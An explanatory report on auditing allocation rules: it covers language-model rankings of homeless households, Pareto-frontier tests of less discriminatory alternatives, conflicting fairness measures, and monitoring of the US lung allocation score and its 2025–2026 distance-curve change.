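In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. The records came from questionnaires the city uses to score vulnerability. To keep the data private, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers.

Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults. The researchers combined the choices using Rank Centrality, which ranks households by how much time a person would spend at each if they kept moving from one household to another that the model put ahead of it. They ran the whole procedure twice and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

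| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The two runs used different random pairs, but that probably explains only part of the disagreement. Each single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons per run, which should be more than enough for a judge with consistent criteria to give similar results in both.

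The researchers also used regression to find which questionnaire answers moved a household up or down the ranking. The most influential answers changed from one run to the next. Living in a car slightly raised a single adult's place in one Llama ranking and slightly lowered it in the other. An auditor who ran the model only once could have published weights that would not match those from a second run.

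Neither model agreed much with the city's main vulnerability score, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. The low correlations don't show that the models were wrong, because the official score is itself a weak standard. It predicted which families and young people received intensive help little better than chance.

Large models did better on a simpler task in the same study, in which they chose one household from each of ten published pairs for longer-term housing. They judged each pair ten times, and their choices were fairly consistent. When they saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, most models consistently chose the household with the better prospects, while GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the one at higher risk. When they saw the households' details instead, they chose the higher-risk household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as untrained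 people do.

### Circles and repeated runs

A ranking can be unreliable even if it comes out the same every time. Suppose a model prefers Marsh to Ortiz, Ortiz to Quinn and Quinn to Marsh. No ranking can respect all three choices, so the order depends on how the software breaks the circle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure such circles with a coefficient of consistency. For a large group it is approximately:

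consistency = 1 − 4 × share of triples that form a circle

A judge scores 1 if no triples form circles and 0 if a quarter of them do, which is the rate that flipping a coin for each pair produces. An auditor can estimate a judge's rate from a small sample, without knowing the right answer for any pair.

Choices can be free of circles within each run and still differ between runs. For example, a judge who invents a new random order for each run produces no circles, but the runs are unrelated. In tests of three models on three groups of homeless households and one set of emergency patients, a small Llama model had the fewest circles in all four data sets. A small Qwen model had the highest agreement between runs in all four, but also the most circles in three of them. If a model produces few circles but its runs disagree, collecting more comparisons may be enough to fix the problem.

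The circles also show that these models' choices don't fit a single scale of need well, so presenting exchange rates as a table of coefficients would make the choices look more orderly than they are. If a model placed every household on one scale and made occasional mistakes, most circles would involve near-ties, and circles would become rare in a group of several hundred. In the real data, the share of circles stayed about the same as the group grew.

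The models in this study had only seven or eight billion parameters, so its results are poor evidence about today's leading models. The tests apply to any model, but neither can detect a consistent bias, so a model that always ranked one ethnic group last could pass both.

### Making an allocation and choosing from a menu

The form of the task can affect the values an auditor infers. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide a few goods, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. They gave each model ten problems from an earlier study of human choices, repeating each problem 100 times.

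When the models had to work out a fair division themselves, they rarely chose the one with the most equal outcomes unless it also had another attractive property. Most often that property was envy-freeness, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. Human respondents chose equal outcomes much more often. But when the researchers listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. The models may have favored equality all along but failed to find the equal division, or the list may have made equality more prominent. An auditor should therefore test a model with questions in the same format the agency will use.

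Matching people's choices is not always an improvement either. In one example from the paper, two people can get benefits of 35 each if one item goes unused, or 45 and 65 if they divide all the items. The equal division is a dominated policy because it gives both people less.

### Training a model on people's choices

An agency that dislikes a model's inferred trade-offs can try to change them. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on kidney choices by 132 people, using 30 choices from each person and keeping back ten for testing. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of the test choices before training and 77% afterwards. When people could also flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models started to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their coin flips came when the person had made a definite choice.

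A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, predicted 78% of the choices when coin flips weren't allowed. It was as accurate as the trained language model, and anyone could read its rules directly.

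## Testing whether a better trade-off was available

Identifying a score's trade-offs doesn't show whether they were necessary. If a housing agency's rule gives disabled applicants fewer flats, the gap may be necessary to keep more tenants housed, or another rule may avoid it while keeping as many tenants housed. An auditor can find out which by estimating the Pareto frontier and seeing where the agency's rule lies relative to it. The MIT team used such frontiers to design the lung score, whereas an auditor uses them to assess a rule already in use.

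Suppose an agency has 100 flats and five possible rules for allocating them. It wants as many tenancies as possible to last a year, and it wants disabled applicants and other applicants to get flats at similar rates.

| Rule | Tenancies that last | Gap (percentage points) | Rule that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | none |
| B | 76 | 10 | none |
| C | 66 | 4 | none |
| D (in use) | 70 | 12 | B |
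| E | 60 | 9 | C |

Rules A, B and C form the frontier. Rule D is dominated because B keeps six more people housed with a gap two points smaller. If the agency is content with 70 lasting tenancies, it can narrow the gap much further. Using rule B with a probability of 40% and rule C otherwise gives an expected 70 tenancies and an average gap of 6.4 points. The agency could therefore remove 5.6 points of the present 12-point gap and still expect 70 tenancies. The remaining 6.4 points are the smallest average gap it can achieve at that level with these five rules.

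### The steps of a frontier audit

1. Fix the capacity. Every alternative must allocate the same 100 flats, or a rule could look better just by housing more people.
2. List the rules the agency may use, including which facts about applicants they may take into account.
3. Estimate each rule's outcomes. This is easiest when the auditor can observe the relevant outcome for everyone, including people the agency passed over. For organs, the auditor has to rely on predictions or simulations.
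4. Search for a rule that dominates the current one.
5. Test that rule on data that the search didn't use, because the best of many rules may look better only by luck.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) turns these steps into a statistical test and applies it to the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. The data covered 48,784 patients, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3% in its care programme.

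The researchers counted a rule as more accurate if both the Black and the white patients it selected had more active chronic conditions, on average, in the following year, and as fairer if the difference between the two groups' averages was smaller. They trained a new model on a random half of the patients, then used the other half to compare the 3% it selected with the hospital's selections. The null hypothesis was that at least one of these three measures did not improve, so they could reject it only if all three improvements were statistically significant.

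If a test relies on a single random split, an auditor who wants to find fault can keep re-splitting the data until the result is significant. With 20 independent tries at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeated splits of the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but an auditor might still be tempted to try. Auerbach and colleagues therefore split the data seven times and used the median p-value, which was 0.01%, well below their threshold of 2.5% (instead of the usual 5%).

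| Average over the seven splits | Hospital's algorithm | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions per Black patient selected | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Conditions per white patient selected | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The average gap fell by 82%, but the test supports the more cautious claim that the hospital could have cut the gap by up to 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

The result depends on what the hospital was trying to achieve. When the researchers measured accuracy by the cost of the selected patients' care, the test no longer found a significant improvement. That is unsurprising, since the algorithm's makers had built it to predict cost. This result doesn't prove that the algorithm was on the frontier, because a test can miss a better rule if there is too little data or the search method is poor.

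### The search that discrimination law asks for

US law on disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than another, includes a similar test. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of an employment case. The claimant first shows that a practice has worse results for a protected group. The employer can reply that the practice serves a genuine business need. The claimant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need without undue hardship to the employer. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that people can also bring such claims over lending and housing.

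There is no settled limit on how much a firm can be expected to give up for an alternative. The US housing department stated in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then in 2023 that some added cost would not rule an alternative out. The difference matters most for a rule that maximizes a single objective. Such a rule can be on the frontier, and so pass a strict dominance test, even though giving up a little of that objective would improve another a lot. In the YouTube data that Rolf and colleagues studied, giving up 0.1% of user engagement at the engagement-maximizing end of the frontier raised average video quality by 1.1%. Near the other end, raising quality by 0.3% meant losing 5.2% of engagement. With Auerbach and colleagues' test, the auditor can allow for this by setting a small acceptable loss of accuracy in advance.

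A firm can search cheaply for a better trade-off by retraining the same model with different random settings. These versions are often about equally accurate but select different people, so some have a smaller gap between groups. Critics object that this search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that the firm may stop when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. If a model costs $500 to train and the firm values each percentage point off the gap at $10,000, it can stop once the expected reduction is below 0.05 points.

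The firm can't know that expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the firm could show to a court. In the credit and housing data, each new model added only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

That certificate covers only the training process the firm chose to repeat. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues for searching across different families of models as well, using mortgage lending as its example. The improvement at the hospital came from predicting illness instead of cost, and even this wider search might have missed it, because every model in the search could still have been trained to predict cost.

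Claimants have a harder task, because they rarely have the firm's data or computing power. Cen and colleagues propose that claimants estimate the frontier instead of building a rival model. A claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a formula for how the frontier moves as models and data grow, and extrapolates to the size of the disputed model. The firm would still have to hand over a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The researchers have tested the formula only on synthetic data, so a court would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

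### How noise blurs the frontier

Poor predictions can hide waste. If an agency's data barely predict who needs a flat, every rule based on them will do badly, and the current rule may lie on the frontier of what those data allow. But the agency could have chosen to collect better data, which might have moved the frontier outwards.

Rolf and colleagues tested this with abalone, a shellfish, by looking for catches that were profitable but spared young animals. Models trained on only 33 animals still produced a useful range of trade-offs. Models trained on 16 predicted ecological value so poorly that giving those predictions any weight made the ecological outcome worse.

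Noise can also make a good rule look wasteful if the auditor judges an alternative by the same predictions that selected it, as happened in the heart simulation. Judging the alternative by real outcomes prevents this. Rolf and colleagues compared their predicted YouTube frontier with results from 541 hand-labelled videos, and the real results were better than predicted. The check was lenient because the model that scored the videos had been trained on the same labels.

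### Which rules lie on the frontier

An auditor can't try every possible rule, but may not need to. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study yes-or-no decisions based on each person's probability of success, such as repaying a loan. They prove that for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to that probability, with a separate threshold for each group. An auditor can therefore try many pairs of thresholds and discard the dominated ones, as Wilms and Heitz did in one example with four million rules. Locating the frontier requires only the distribution of probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than each person's probability.

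Some of these are upper thresholds, which accept the people least likely to succeed and reject the rest. To see why, suppose a clinic treats people who may have a disease. Treating someone who has it is worth 1 to both the clinic and the patient. Treating someone who doesn't have it is worth −0.5 to the clinic and −1 to the patient. The fairness measure is the gap between two groups' average benefit, and one group's average is higher.

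The clinic can narrow the gap by making the leading group worse off. It loses the least, and only a little, if it starts by treating more people in that group who are probably healthy, which harms them. Once it treats everyone in the group, it has to start turning people away to narrow the gap further.

| Chance of disease | Clinic's loss if it refuses | Patient's loss if it refuses | Clinic's loss per unit of patient's loss |
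|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The frontier rule excludes the surest cases first because refusing them removes the most benefit for each unit the clinic loses. Wilms and Heitz found that, in a synthetic population with these values, every frontier rule with a gap below 0.18 used an upper threshold for one group.

Such a rule withholds treatment from the people it would help most and gives it to people it will probably harm. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't justify a rule if the fairness measure rewards making people worse off. A measure based only on the worse-off group's benefit doesn't reward this. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on German credit records. Rules that served the worse-off group best kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility, while rules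 that completely closed the gap between groups kept less than 75%.

In the same data, rules with some randomness narrowed the gap more than fixed thresholds did. This seems to contradict Wilms and Heitz, who find that fixed thresholds are enough, but Gupta and colleagues considered only lower thresholds.

### When capacity sets the threshold

Wilms and Heitz put no limit on how many people a rule may accept. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) adds a strict limit and requires one threshold for everybody. Its method finds the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups. If that threshold would select too many people, the method raises it until the number selected is within the limit.

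With places for 25% of people, capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 tests on income, criminal reoffending and diabetes data. That figure depends heavily on which weights the researchers tried for missed cases. The share was 32% at a weight of 0.5, 72% at 1 and 98% at 2. Raising capacity from 10% to 30% increased the share of high-risk people reached from 26% to 53%.

In the reoffending data, increasing the weight on equality sixfold narrowed the gap by 16% but reduced the share of high-risk people reached by 19%. With one score and one threshold, that share can fall only if the threshold rises, so the method narrowed the gap by leaving places empty.

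An agency that fills every place from the top of one ranking cannot choose the threshold. The same is true of a match run, where the number of organs determines how far down the list the offers go. To find a better trade-off in either case, an auditor has to change the ranking's weights, rating scales or predicted outcomes, or add a lottery.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

The result of a frontier audit, like implied welfare weights, depends on how the auditor measures people's gains. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares two reasonable measures. Improvement is how much better off people are than they would be with the least helpful service. Regret is how far they fall short of what the most helpful service would have given them.

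Suppose households like Ward have a 90% chance of staying housed with a support worker and 80% without, while households like Ellis have an 80% chance with one and 30% without. If the agency tosses a coin for each household, half of each group gets support. Compared with no support, the average chance of staying housed rises by 25 percentage points in Ellis's group and 5 in Ward's, so the coin toss favours Ellis's group. But regret, the shortfall from a group's best outcome, is also 25 points for Ellis's group and 5 for Ward's, so by regret the coin toss favours Ward's group.

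Mashiat and colleagues prove that the two gaps, counted in the same direction, always add up to the difference in what the groups have at stake. Here the gaps are 20 points each, and they add up to the 40-point difference between the stakes of Ellis's group (50 points) and Ward's (10 points). No allocation can close both gaps unless the stakes are equal.

The same conflict appeared in records of 3,375 homeless households that had received emergency shelter, rapid rehousing or longer transitional housing. The researchers measured each household's predicted chance of not needing homeless services again within two years. Compared with families with children, households without children improved by 1.3 percentage points more but fell 1.6 points further short of their best outcome. Closing the improvement gap would widen the shortfall gap, or regret gap, to 2.9 points, so whether an auditor called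 the change fairer would depend on which gap they measured. Black men likewise improved more than white men but had higher regret.

Mashiat and colleagues also show that the group a rule seems to favour can switch when gains are measured as ratios instead of differences. The choice between logarithms and pesos mattered similarly in the PROGRESA audit.

An auditor can treat both gaps as objectives, but fewer rules will then dominate others. Or the agency can say which measure fits the service's purpose. Regret seems a poor fit for a very scarce resource, because it compares each person's outcome with one that most people could never have had.

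### Alternatives that the agency couldn't use

An agency may object that it could not have used the better rule. The clearest case is a rule that sets separate thresholds for different groups. Singh and colleagues note that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex, and that similar restrictions apply to lending. An auditor who includes such rules in the frontier will overstate the waste when measuring the agency's distance from it. Other rules may need data the agency lacks when it decides, or a score it couldn't explain to applicants.

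The auditor can answer by excluding those rules, because Auerbach and colleagues' test works with almost any set of permitted rules. Their alternative for the hospital did not use race, kept the 3% capacity and drew on patient data such as past diagnoses, costs and test results. The hospital could therefore hardly have objected that the alternative set illegal separate thresholds by race or enrolled too many people to be practical.

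Restricting the list can also show how much a legal restriction worsens the available trade-off. Suppose rule B in the first table has a separate threshold for disabled applicants, and the agency may not use it. No single rule then dominates rule D, but a lottery that uses rule A with a probability of two-sevenths and rule C otherwise still gives an expected 70 tenancies, with an average gap of 8.6 points instead of 12. With rule B the agency could have reached 6.4, so the ban adds 2.2 points to the gap. Rule D is on the frontier only if lotteries are also unavailable.

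It isn't always clear which rules a ban covers. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that predicted people's incomes from US census records without access to the protected trait. When it had to narrow the gap between groups, it in effect applied a different threshold to each, apparently because other facts in the records revealed each person's group.

The result can therefore depend on which rules are permitted. An agency could exclude every rule that beats its own, and a critic could include rules that nobody could operate. Both would be harder to do if the agency and the critic had to agree on the list, and give a reason for each exclusion, before anyone calculated the outcomes.

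## Monitoring a score in use: US lung allocation from 2023 to 2026

The lung score took effect on 9 March 2023, so its designers' forecasts can be compared with what happened. Deaths on the waiting list fell, but patients with type O blood fared worse, and more lungs went to patients out of priority order. The OPTN made an emergency change to the score in response to the increase in out-of-order allocation. Patient groups and many transplant doctors oppose the change.

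### The first year

Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared the year before the change with the year after it. They gave most results per 100 patient-years, a unit that measures the total time all patients spent waiting. For example, 200 patients who each wait six months make 100 patient-years.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years (95% interval) | 281 (270–291) | 327 (316–339) |
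| Deaths, or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years (95% interval) | 24.3 (21.3–27.6) | 17.3 (14.7–20.2) |
| Number of lung transplants | 2,741 | 3,047 |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 192 | 385 |

The intervals don't overlap, so neither improvement is likely to be due to chance. But the number of organ donors also rose by about 10%, which the score can't have caused. Even if hospitals had transplanted the same 17% of donors' lungs as in the year before, the additional donors would have supplied about three-quarters of the extra lungs. The higher transplant rate is therefore weak evidence for the score. In the simulations by Valapour and colleagues, the score barely changed the number of transplants.

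The 29% fall in deaths and removals is within the forecast range of 13% to 40%. Extra donors would have prevented some deaths under the old tiers too, so the score probably caused only part of the fall.

A simulation by Valapour and colleagues predicted well how far lungs would travel immediately after the rule took effect, but not two years later. It projected that the median distance would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles, and Weiss and Weibel (2023) reported exactly that rise for the first six months in *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report*. The median was 424 in about the last five months of the first year, and by November 2025 the chair of the lung committee put it at 500.

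Finding a recipient also took more work. In the six-month comparison, the median number of hospitals that received an offer before one accepted rose from 4 to 10, but the median time a lung spent in cold storage rose only from 6.1 to 6.6 hours.

Some groups gained as the designers had intended. The transplant rate for the shortest adults, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, rose by 40%, while the rate for the tallest fell slightly. Lungs for the most urgent patients travelled a median of 527 nautical miles, compared with 318 for the least urgent. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early studies, reports no drop in short-term survival after transplant.

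### Blood type O

Type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can receive only type O lungs. Three months after the score came into use, monitoring showed that type O patients were getting fewer transplants than before. Over six months, their transplants fell from 646 to 601, while everyone else's rose from 741 to 942.

The committee corrected this on 27 September 2023 by changing the rating scale for blood type. The new scale gives 5 points to type O, 2.2 to type B, 0.3 to type A and none to type AB. The weight stayed at 5%. Weiss and Hawkins compared three periods of 163 days each.

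| | Old tiers | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type O, transplants per 100 patient-years | 256 | 218 | 263 |
| Type A | 324 | 470 | 437 |
| Type B | 353 | 518 | 479 |
| Type AB | 440 | 897 | 989 |
| Share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients | 86% | 74% | 89% |

Before the correction, transplants from type O donors rose from 665 to 766, but the number going to type O patients fell from 570 to 568. The whole increase went to patients with other blood types, who could also have used lungs from donors who were not type O.

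After the correction, the transplant rate for type O patients had fully recovered to its level under the tiers, but it had not recovered relative to the rate for type A patients. It was 79% of the type A rate under the tiers, 46% before the correction and 60% after it. According to OPTN, an October 2025 review of two years of data found the same pattern. Every blood type had a higher transplant rate than under the tiers, but type O had gained the least.

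Monitoring deaths alone would not have revealed the problem. Among type O patients, deaths and removals fell from 25.7 to 17.4 per 100 patient-years while their transplant rate dropped. The urgency points may explain this, because a type O patient who became ill enough could still reach the top of the list. Type O recipients were sicker at transplant, with a median of 0.86 urgency points compared with 0.56 for type A.

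*Factors associated with waitlist clinical deterioration among United States lung transplant recipients* (Mupfudze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline in 2,395 people who joined the list and received lungs in the score's first year. Between listing and transplant, type O patients lost 13 more days of expected one-year survival than otherwise similar patients. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because the study could include only transplant recipients and so misses anyone who deteriorated and died waiting.

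The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Between 80% and 95% of patients of each blood type eventually received a transplant, with only small differences between types. The gap in transplant rates is much larger because the rate reflects both how many patients get lungs and how quickly. A type O patient who waits 49 days for a transplant and a type A patient who waits 24 count equally in the share transplanted.

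By October 2025 the committee had simulations of a second correction. In them, raising the weight on blood type narrowed the gap without increasing deaths or travel distance, and a better rating scale could narrow it further. A new scale could do little at the existing 5% weight, because type O patients already had the maximum rating. The Board then told the committee to deal with lungs allocated out of sequence first.

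### Lungs placed out of sequence

An HRSA official told the committee that about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the practice was growing and was associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. The monitoring data therefore include the effects of departing from the score's ranking as well as the effects of the score itself.

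The Board's reason for the delay was that out-of-sequence placement might stop a new blood-type rule from working. But out-of-sequence placement seems to have only a small effect on type O patients. The committee heard that 87% of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients when procurement organisations followed the list, and 78% when they didn't. If 15% of those lungs went out of sequence, the overall share was 85.65%, and perfect compliance would raise it by 1.35 percentage points, or about 23 transplants a year at late-2023 volume. This assumes that compliance would change nothing else, but the effect would have to be several times larger to explain much of the gap.

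Out-of-sequence placement also affects the simulations, because the simulator was trained on records that don't distinguish lungs placed in sequence from the rest. Its forecasts for any new rule therefore include an unknown amount of bypassing.

HRSA thought the score itself had caused much of the rise. After the score began, compliance fell most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new rules had changed allocation most, and fell less in the West, where they had changed it little. This regional pattern is better evidence than a national before-and-after comparison, because a cause that affected the whole country equally could not produce it.

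HRSA suggested a logistical cause for out-of-sequence placement. The median number of different hospitals among the first 25 places on a match run had risen from about 8 to 15, according to OPTN, and out-of-sequence placement was more common when the number was higher. A procurement organisation that must call 15 hospitals may instead offer the lungs to one it expects to accept them.

Committee members had several objections. Most departures from the list happened near the top, before the procurement organisation had contacted many hospitals. A few organisations accounted for most of these departures. A member from a different procurement organisation said it had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit and one because a hospital had withdrawn late. Another member pointed out that hospitals get an hour to answer the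 first offer and then half an hour for each further patient, even when several patients are at the same hospital. Reaching the twentieth patient can take 11 hours, however few hospitals are involved.

Kidneys complicate HRSA's argument too, because their out-of-sequence placement also grew sharply while they were still allocated under the older tiers. The problem can therefore arise without a composite score. Wider geographic sharing may be the common cause, and a representative of the Scientific Registry agreed that wider sharing and out-of-sequence placement were correlated across organs.

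### Five weeks to an emergency vote

On 16 October 2025, the Board asked the lung committee for changes to simplify logistics and improve compliance. The first simulation kept the existing distance curves and raised their weight. This shortened journeys, but it probably increased deaths and made access worse for type O patients. The committee said it would oppose any change expected to increase deaths on the waiting list.

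On 13 November, a participant in the committee's meeting said that a substantial increase in the weight would add only two deaths per 100 patient-years. Patients waited a total of about 930 patient-years in the score's first year, so that would mean about 19 more deaths a year. The committee also discussed taking the points from post-transplant survival alone, which might have protected people still waiting. It asked for simulations of three new distance curves instead, and had no time to test different urgency curves alongside them, according to OPTN.

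The results arrived four days later. The option the Board later adopted combined a 15% weight with a curve that falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. In simulation, it cut the typical journey by about 100 miles and left 14 hospitals in the first 25 places. It also raised deaths slightly, by an amount "within confidence intervals", meaning that the simulation couldn't distinguish the increase from zero but didn't rule one out.

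Twelve committee members voted to keep the score unchanged while they monitored the data, and none voted for a change. Several wanted three to six more months of data first. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine picked the 15% option and three abstained, according to OPTN.

The Board approved that option as an emergency action on 20 November, by 30 votes to 2. The new rule took effect on 7 May 2026, nearly six months later, so the OPTN could have collected most of the data the committee wanted without delaying the change.

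### What the new distance curve does

The new curve matters much more than the new weight. But public argument has concentrated on the five points that moved to placement efficiency, and the Board's resolution specifies only the percentage.

Under the old rule, distance earned two sets of up to 5 points. For a hospital more than 90 nautical miles from the donor, at distance d, they were:

travel points = 5 × (1 − (7,411 + 21.15d)/116,989)

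proximity points = 5 × 0.875/(1 + e^(0.0025(d − 1,500)))

The new rule has a single curve made of straight segments, which OPTN sets out in the policy text. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles it is:

placement efficiency points = 15 × (0.85 − 0.001 × (d − 400))

The middle column below shows what would have happened if the Board had raised the weight and kept the old curves.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Old rule | Old curves at 15% | New rule |
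|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.83 | 14.75 | 14.70 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 600 | 8.10 | 12.15 | 9.75 |
| 800 | 7.69 | 11.53 | 6.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |

The gap between a hospital at 50 nautical miles and one at 800 grows from 2.1 points to 8.0. Changing the weight alone would have raised it to 3.2, so about four-fifths of the increase comes from the curve.

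Suppose Novak's hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor and Reid's is 50. Under the old rule, Novak leads by 5 points before distance is counted and by 2.9 after. The new rule reduces the 5-point lead to 4.7, because the weights on everything else fell in proportion, and then subtracts 8.0 for distance, which leaves Novak 3.2 points behind. If only the distance weight had changed, Novak would still be 1.5 points ahead.

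The same calculation shows how much sicker a distant patient now has to be to rank first. If Reid is expected to survive 330 days of the next year without a transplant, and the two patients differ only in urgency and distance, Novak now ranks first only with an expected survival of fewer than about 110 days, compared with about 225 before.

Type O patients lose protection in a similar way. Their blood type puts them 4.7 points ahead of an otherwise identical type A patient under the old weights. If the type A patient was 50 nautical miles from the donor, the type O patient used to rank higher up to about 1,600 miles away. That limit is now about 565 miles. Children keep most of their advantage. Being under 18 at listing is still worth 18.9 points, which is more than a patient can lose because of distance, although a child can still rank below an adult whose need is much more urgent.

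The vice chair worried that a steep curve would bring back something like the old distance circles. The new curve has no sudden drops, so hospitals at 398 and 402 miles differ by only about 0.03 points. Beyond 400 miles, however, each extra 100 miles subtracts 1.5 points, about seven times as much as before.

Valapour and colleagues simulated a 15% weight but kept the old curves, so they did not test this rule. The closest match in the table is the middle column, not the last one.

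### The case for the change and the case against

The Board and HRSA made a legal argument as well as a logistical one. Federal law requires organs to be allocated according to the policy, and HRSA said widespread departures exposed the OPTN to lawsuits whose costs took money away from patients. A ranking also does not protect anyone if organisations ignore it. HRSA's representative argued that because a composite score is easy to adjust, the OPTN could act, watch the results and correct any harm.

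By the time of the vote, out-of-sequence placement of lungs had fallen close to its level before the score, without a rule change. The OPTN Board summary describes this as encouraging, but members reasonably questioned whether the improvement would last once scrutiny eased. They also considered whether acting on lungs would help restart work on composite scores for other organs.

The Board's case is weakest on whether the change will improve compliance. Nobody simulated compliance, because it depends on how people behave. The committee used the number of hospitals near the top of the list as a stand-in. That number was about 8 under the tiers, and the chosen rule lowers it from about 16 to 14. If this number drives bypassing, the new rule undoes only about a quarter of the increase. OPTN says in its proposal that the change won't eliminate out-of-sequence placement.

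It could even make the problem worse. The Scientific Registry's representative warned that hospitals might look for ways around the list to help short and type O patients who had lost access. Committee members preferred more direct remedies, such as offering lungs to several hospitals at once and having the OPTN's compliance committee deal with the organisations that bypassed the list most often.

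In a letter to HRSA and the OPTN, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that out-of-sequence placement was "a problem that has largely resolved itself". Its *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) adds that the Board overrode a unanimous committee and skipped advance public comment. Both complaints are largely fair, but the committee had chosen the adopted option as its fallback.

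In a comment on OPTN's proposal page, the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium asked the Board to suspend the change until the committee had modelled it and made a formal recommendation. It said that OPTN had shared no comparable modelling with the transplant community. The committee's summary describes simulations of the adopted rule but gives no figures for deaths, so critics can't use it to check how large the expected increase was.

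Some objections misstate the change. An early version of a template letter said all five points came from biological disadvantage, but only 0.83 did. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, nearly 350 people had used its letter-writing page shortly before comments closed on 3 July 2026. This shows how strongly patients feel, but identical letters add no new evidence about the change's effects.

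Another comment, on an OPTN page, claimed that patients in California and Washington would lose most. Western hospitals are far apart, so fewer donors are within 400 nautical miles of each one. But lungs donated nearby are now less likely to leave the region. The simulation team told the committee that it had not classified hospitals as urban or rural, and the summaries include no regional results. If patients in the West do lose, it will be because of a change meant to address a problem that HRSA found mainly in other regions.

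### What the monitoring plan can detect

OPTN's plan divides the data into five periods.

| Period | Dates |
|---|---|
| Old tiers | September 2021 – February 2023 |
| Original score | March 2023 – 26 September 2023 |
| After the blood-type correction | 27 September 2023 – 4 August 2025 |
| Greater awareness of out-of-sequence placement | 5 August 2025 – 6 May 2026 |
| New distance rule | From 7 May 2026 |

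The fourth period is a good idea because without it, the new rule would get credit for an improvement that began nine months earlier. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because compliance was changing within the period. Suppose the out-of-sequence share fell steadily from 16% to 6% over those nine months and then stayed at 6%. The averages for the last two periods would be 11% and 6%, even though the new rule had no effect. The committee is due to receive monthly figures, which would show the trend.

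The plan covers subgroups including age, blood type, height, immune sensitisation, region and urgency. It also groups hospitals by how many others are within 250 nautical miles, which should help test the claim about the West. The list omits sex and race, although the Scientific Registry's representative had warned that losses for short patients fall mainly on women. It also omits survival after transplant, which makes up almost a quarter of the score. OPTN describes these measures as a sample that may change.

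The new plan classifies every hospital by the number of transplants it did in 2025, before the rule changed, which fixes a flaw in the earlier monitoring. Weiss and Hawkins found that the transplant rate fell from 182 to 160 at small hospitals and rose from 336 to 407 at large ones. But they classified hospitals by their transplants in each period, so a hospital that gained enough transplants could move into a larger class. The number of patients at medium-sized hospitals fell from 1,189 to 683 while the number at large ones rose from 2,297 to 2,931, which suggests that several hospitals moved.

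Deaths are harder to monitor because there are few of them. HRSA suggested that useful results would be available after about two months. That may be true of distance and compliance, which can be measured in every match run, but the first-year rates imply only about 27 deaths and removals in two months, or 161 a year. The table shows how large an increase between two periods of equal length would have to be for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

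| Length of each period | Expected deaths and removals | Detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 27 | 92% |
| 1 year | 161 | 34% |
| 10 years | 1,610 | 10% |

The shortest adults had about 41 deaths and removals in the first year, so even a one-year comparison would detect only an increase of about 72% or more. Finding no increase in such a group would be weak evidence that the rule had not harmed it.

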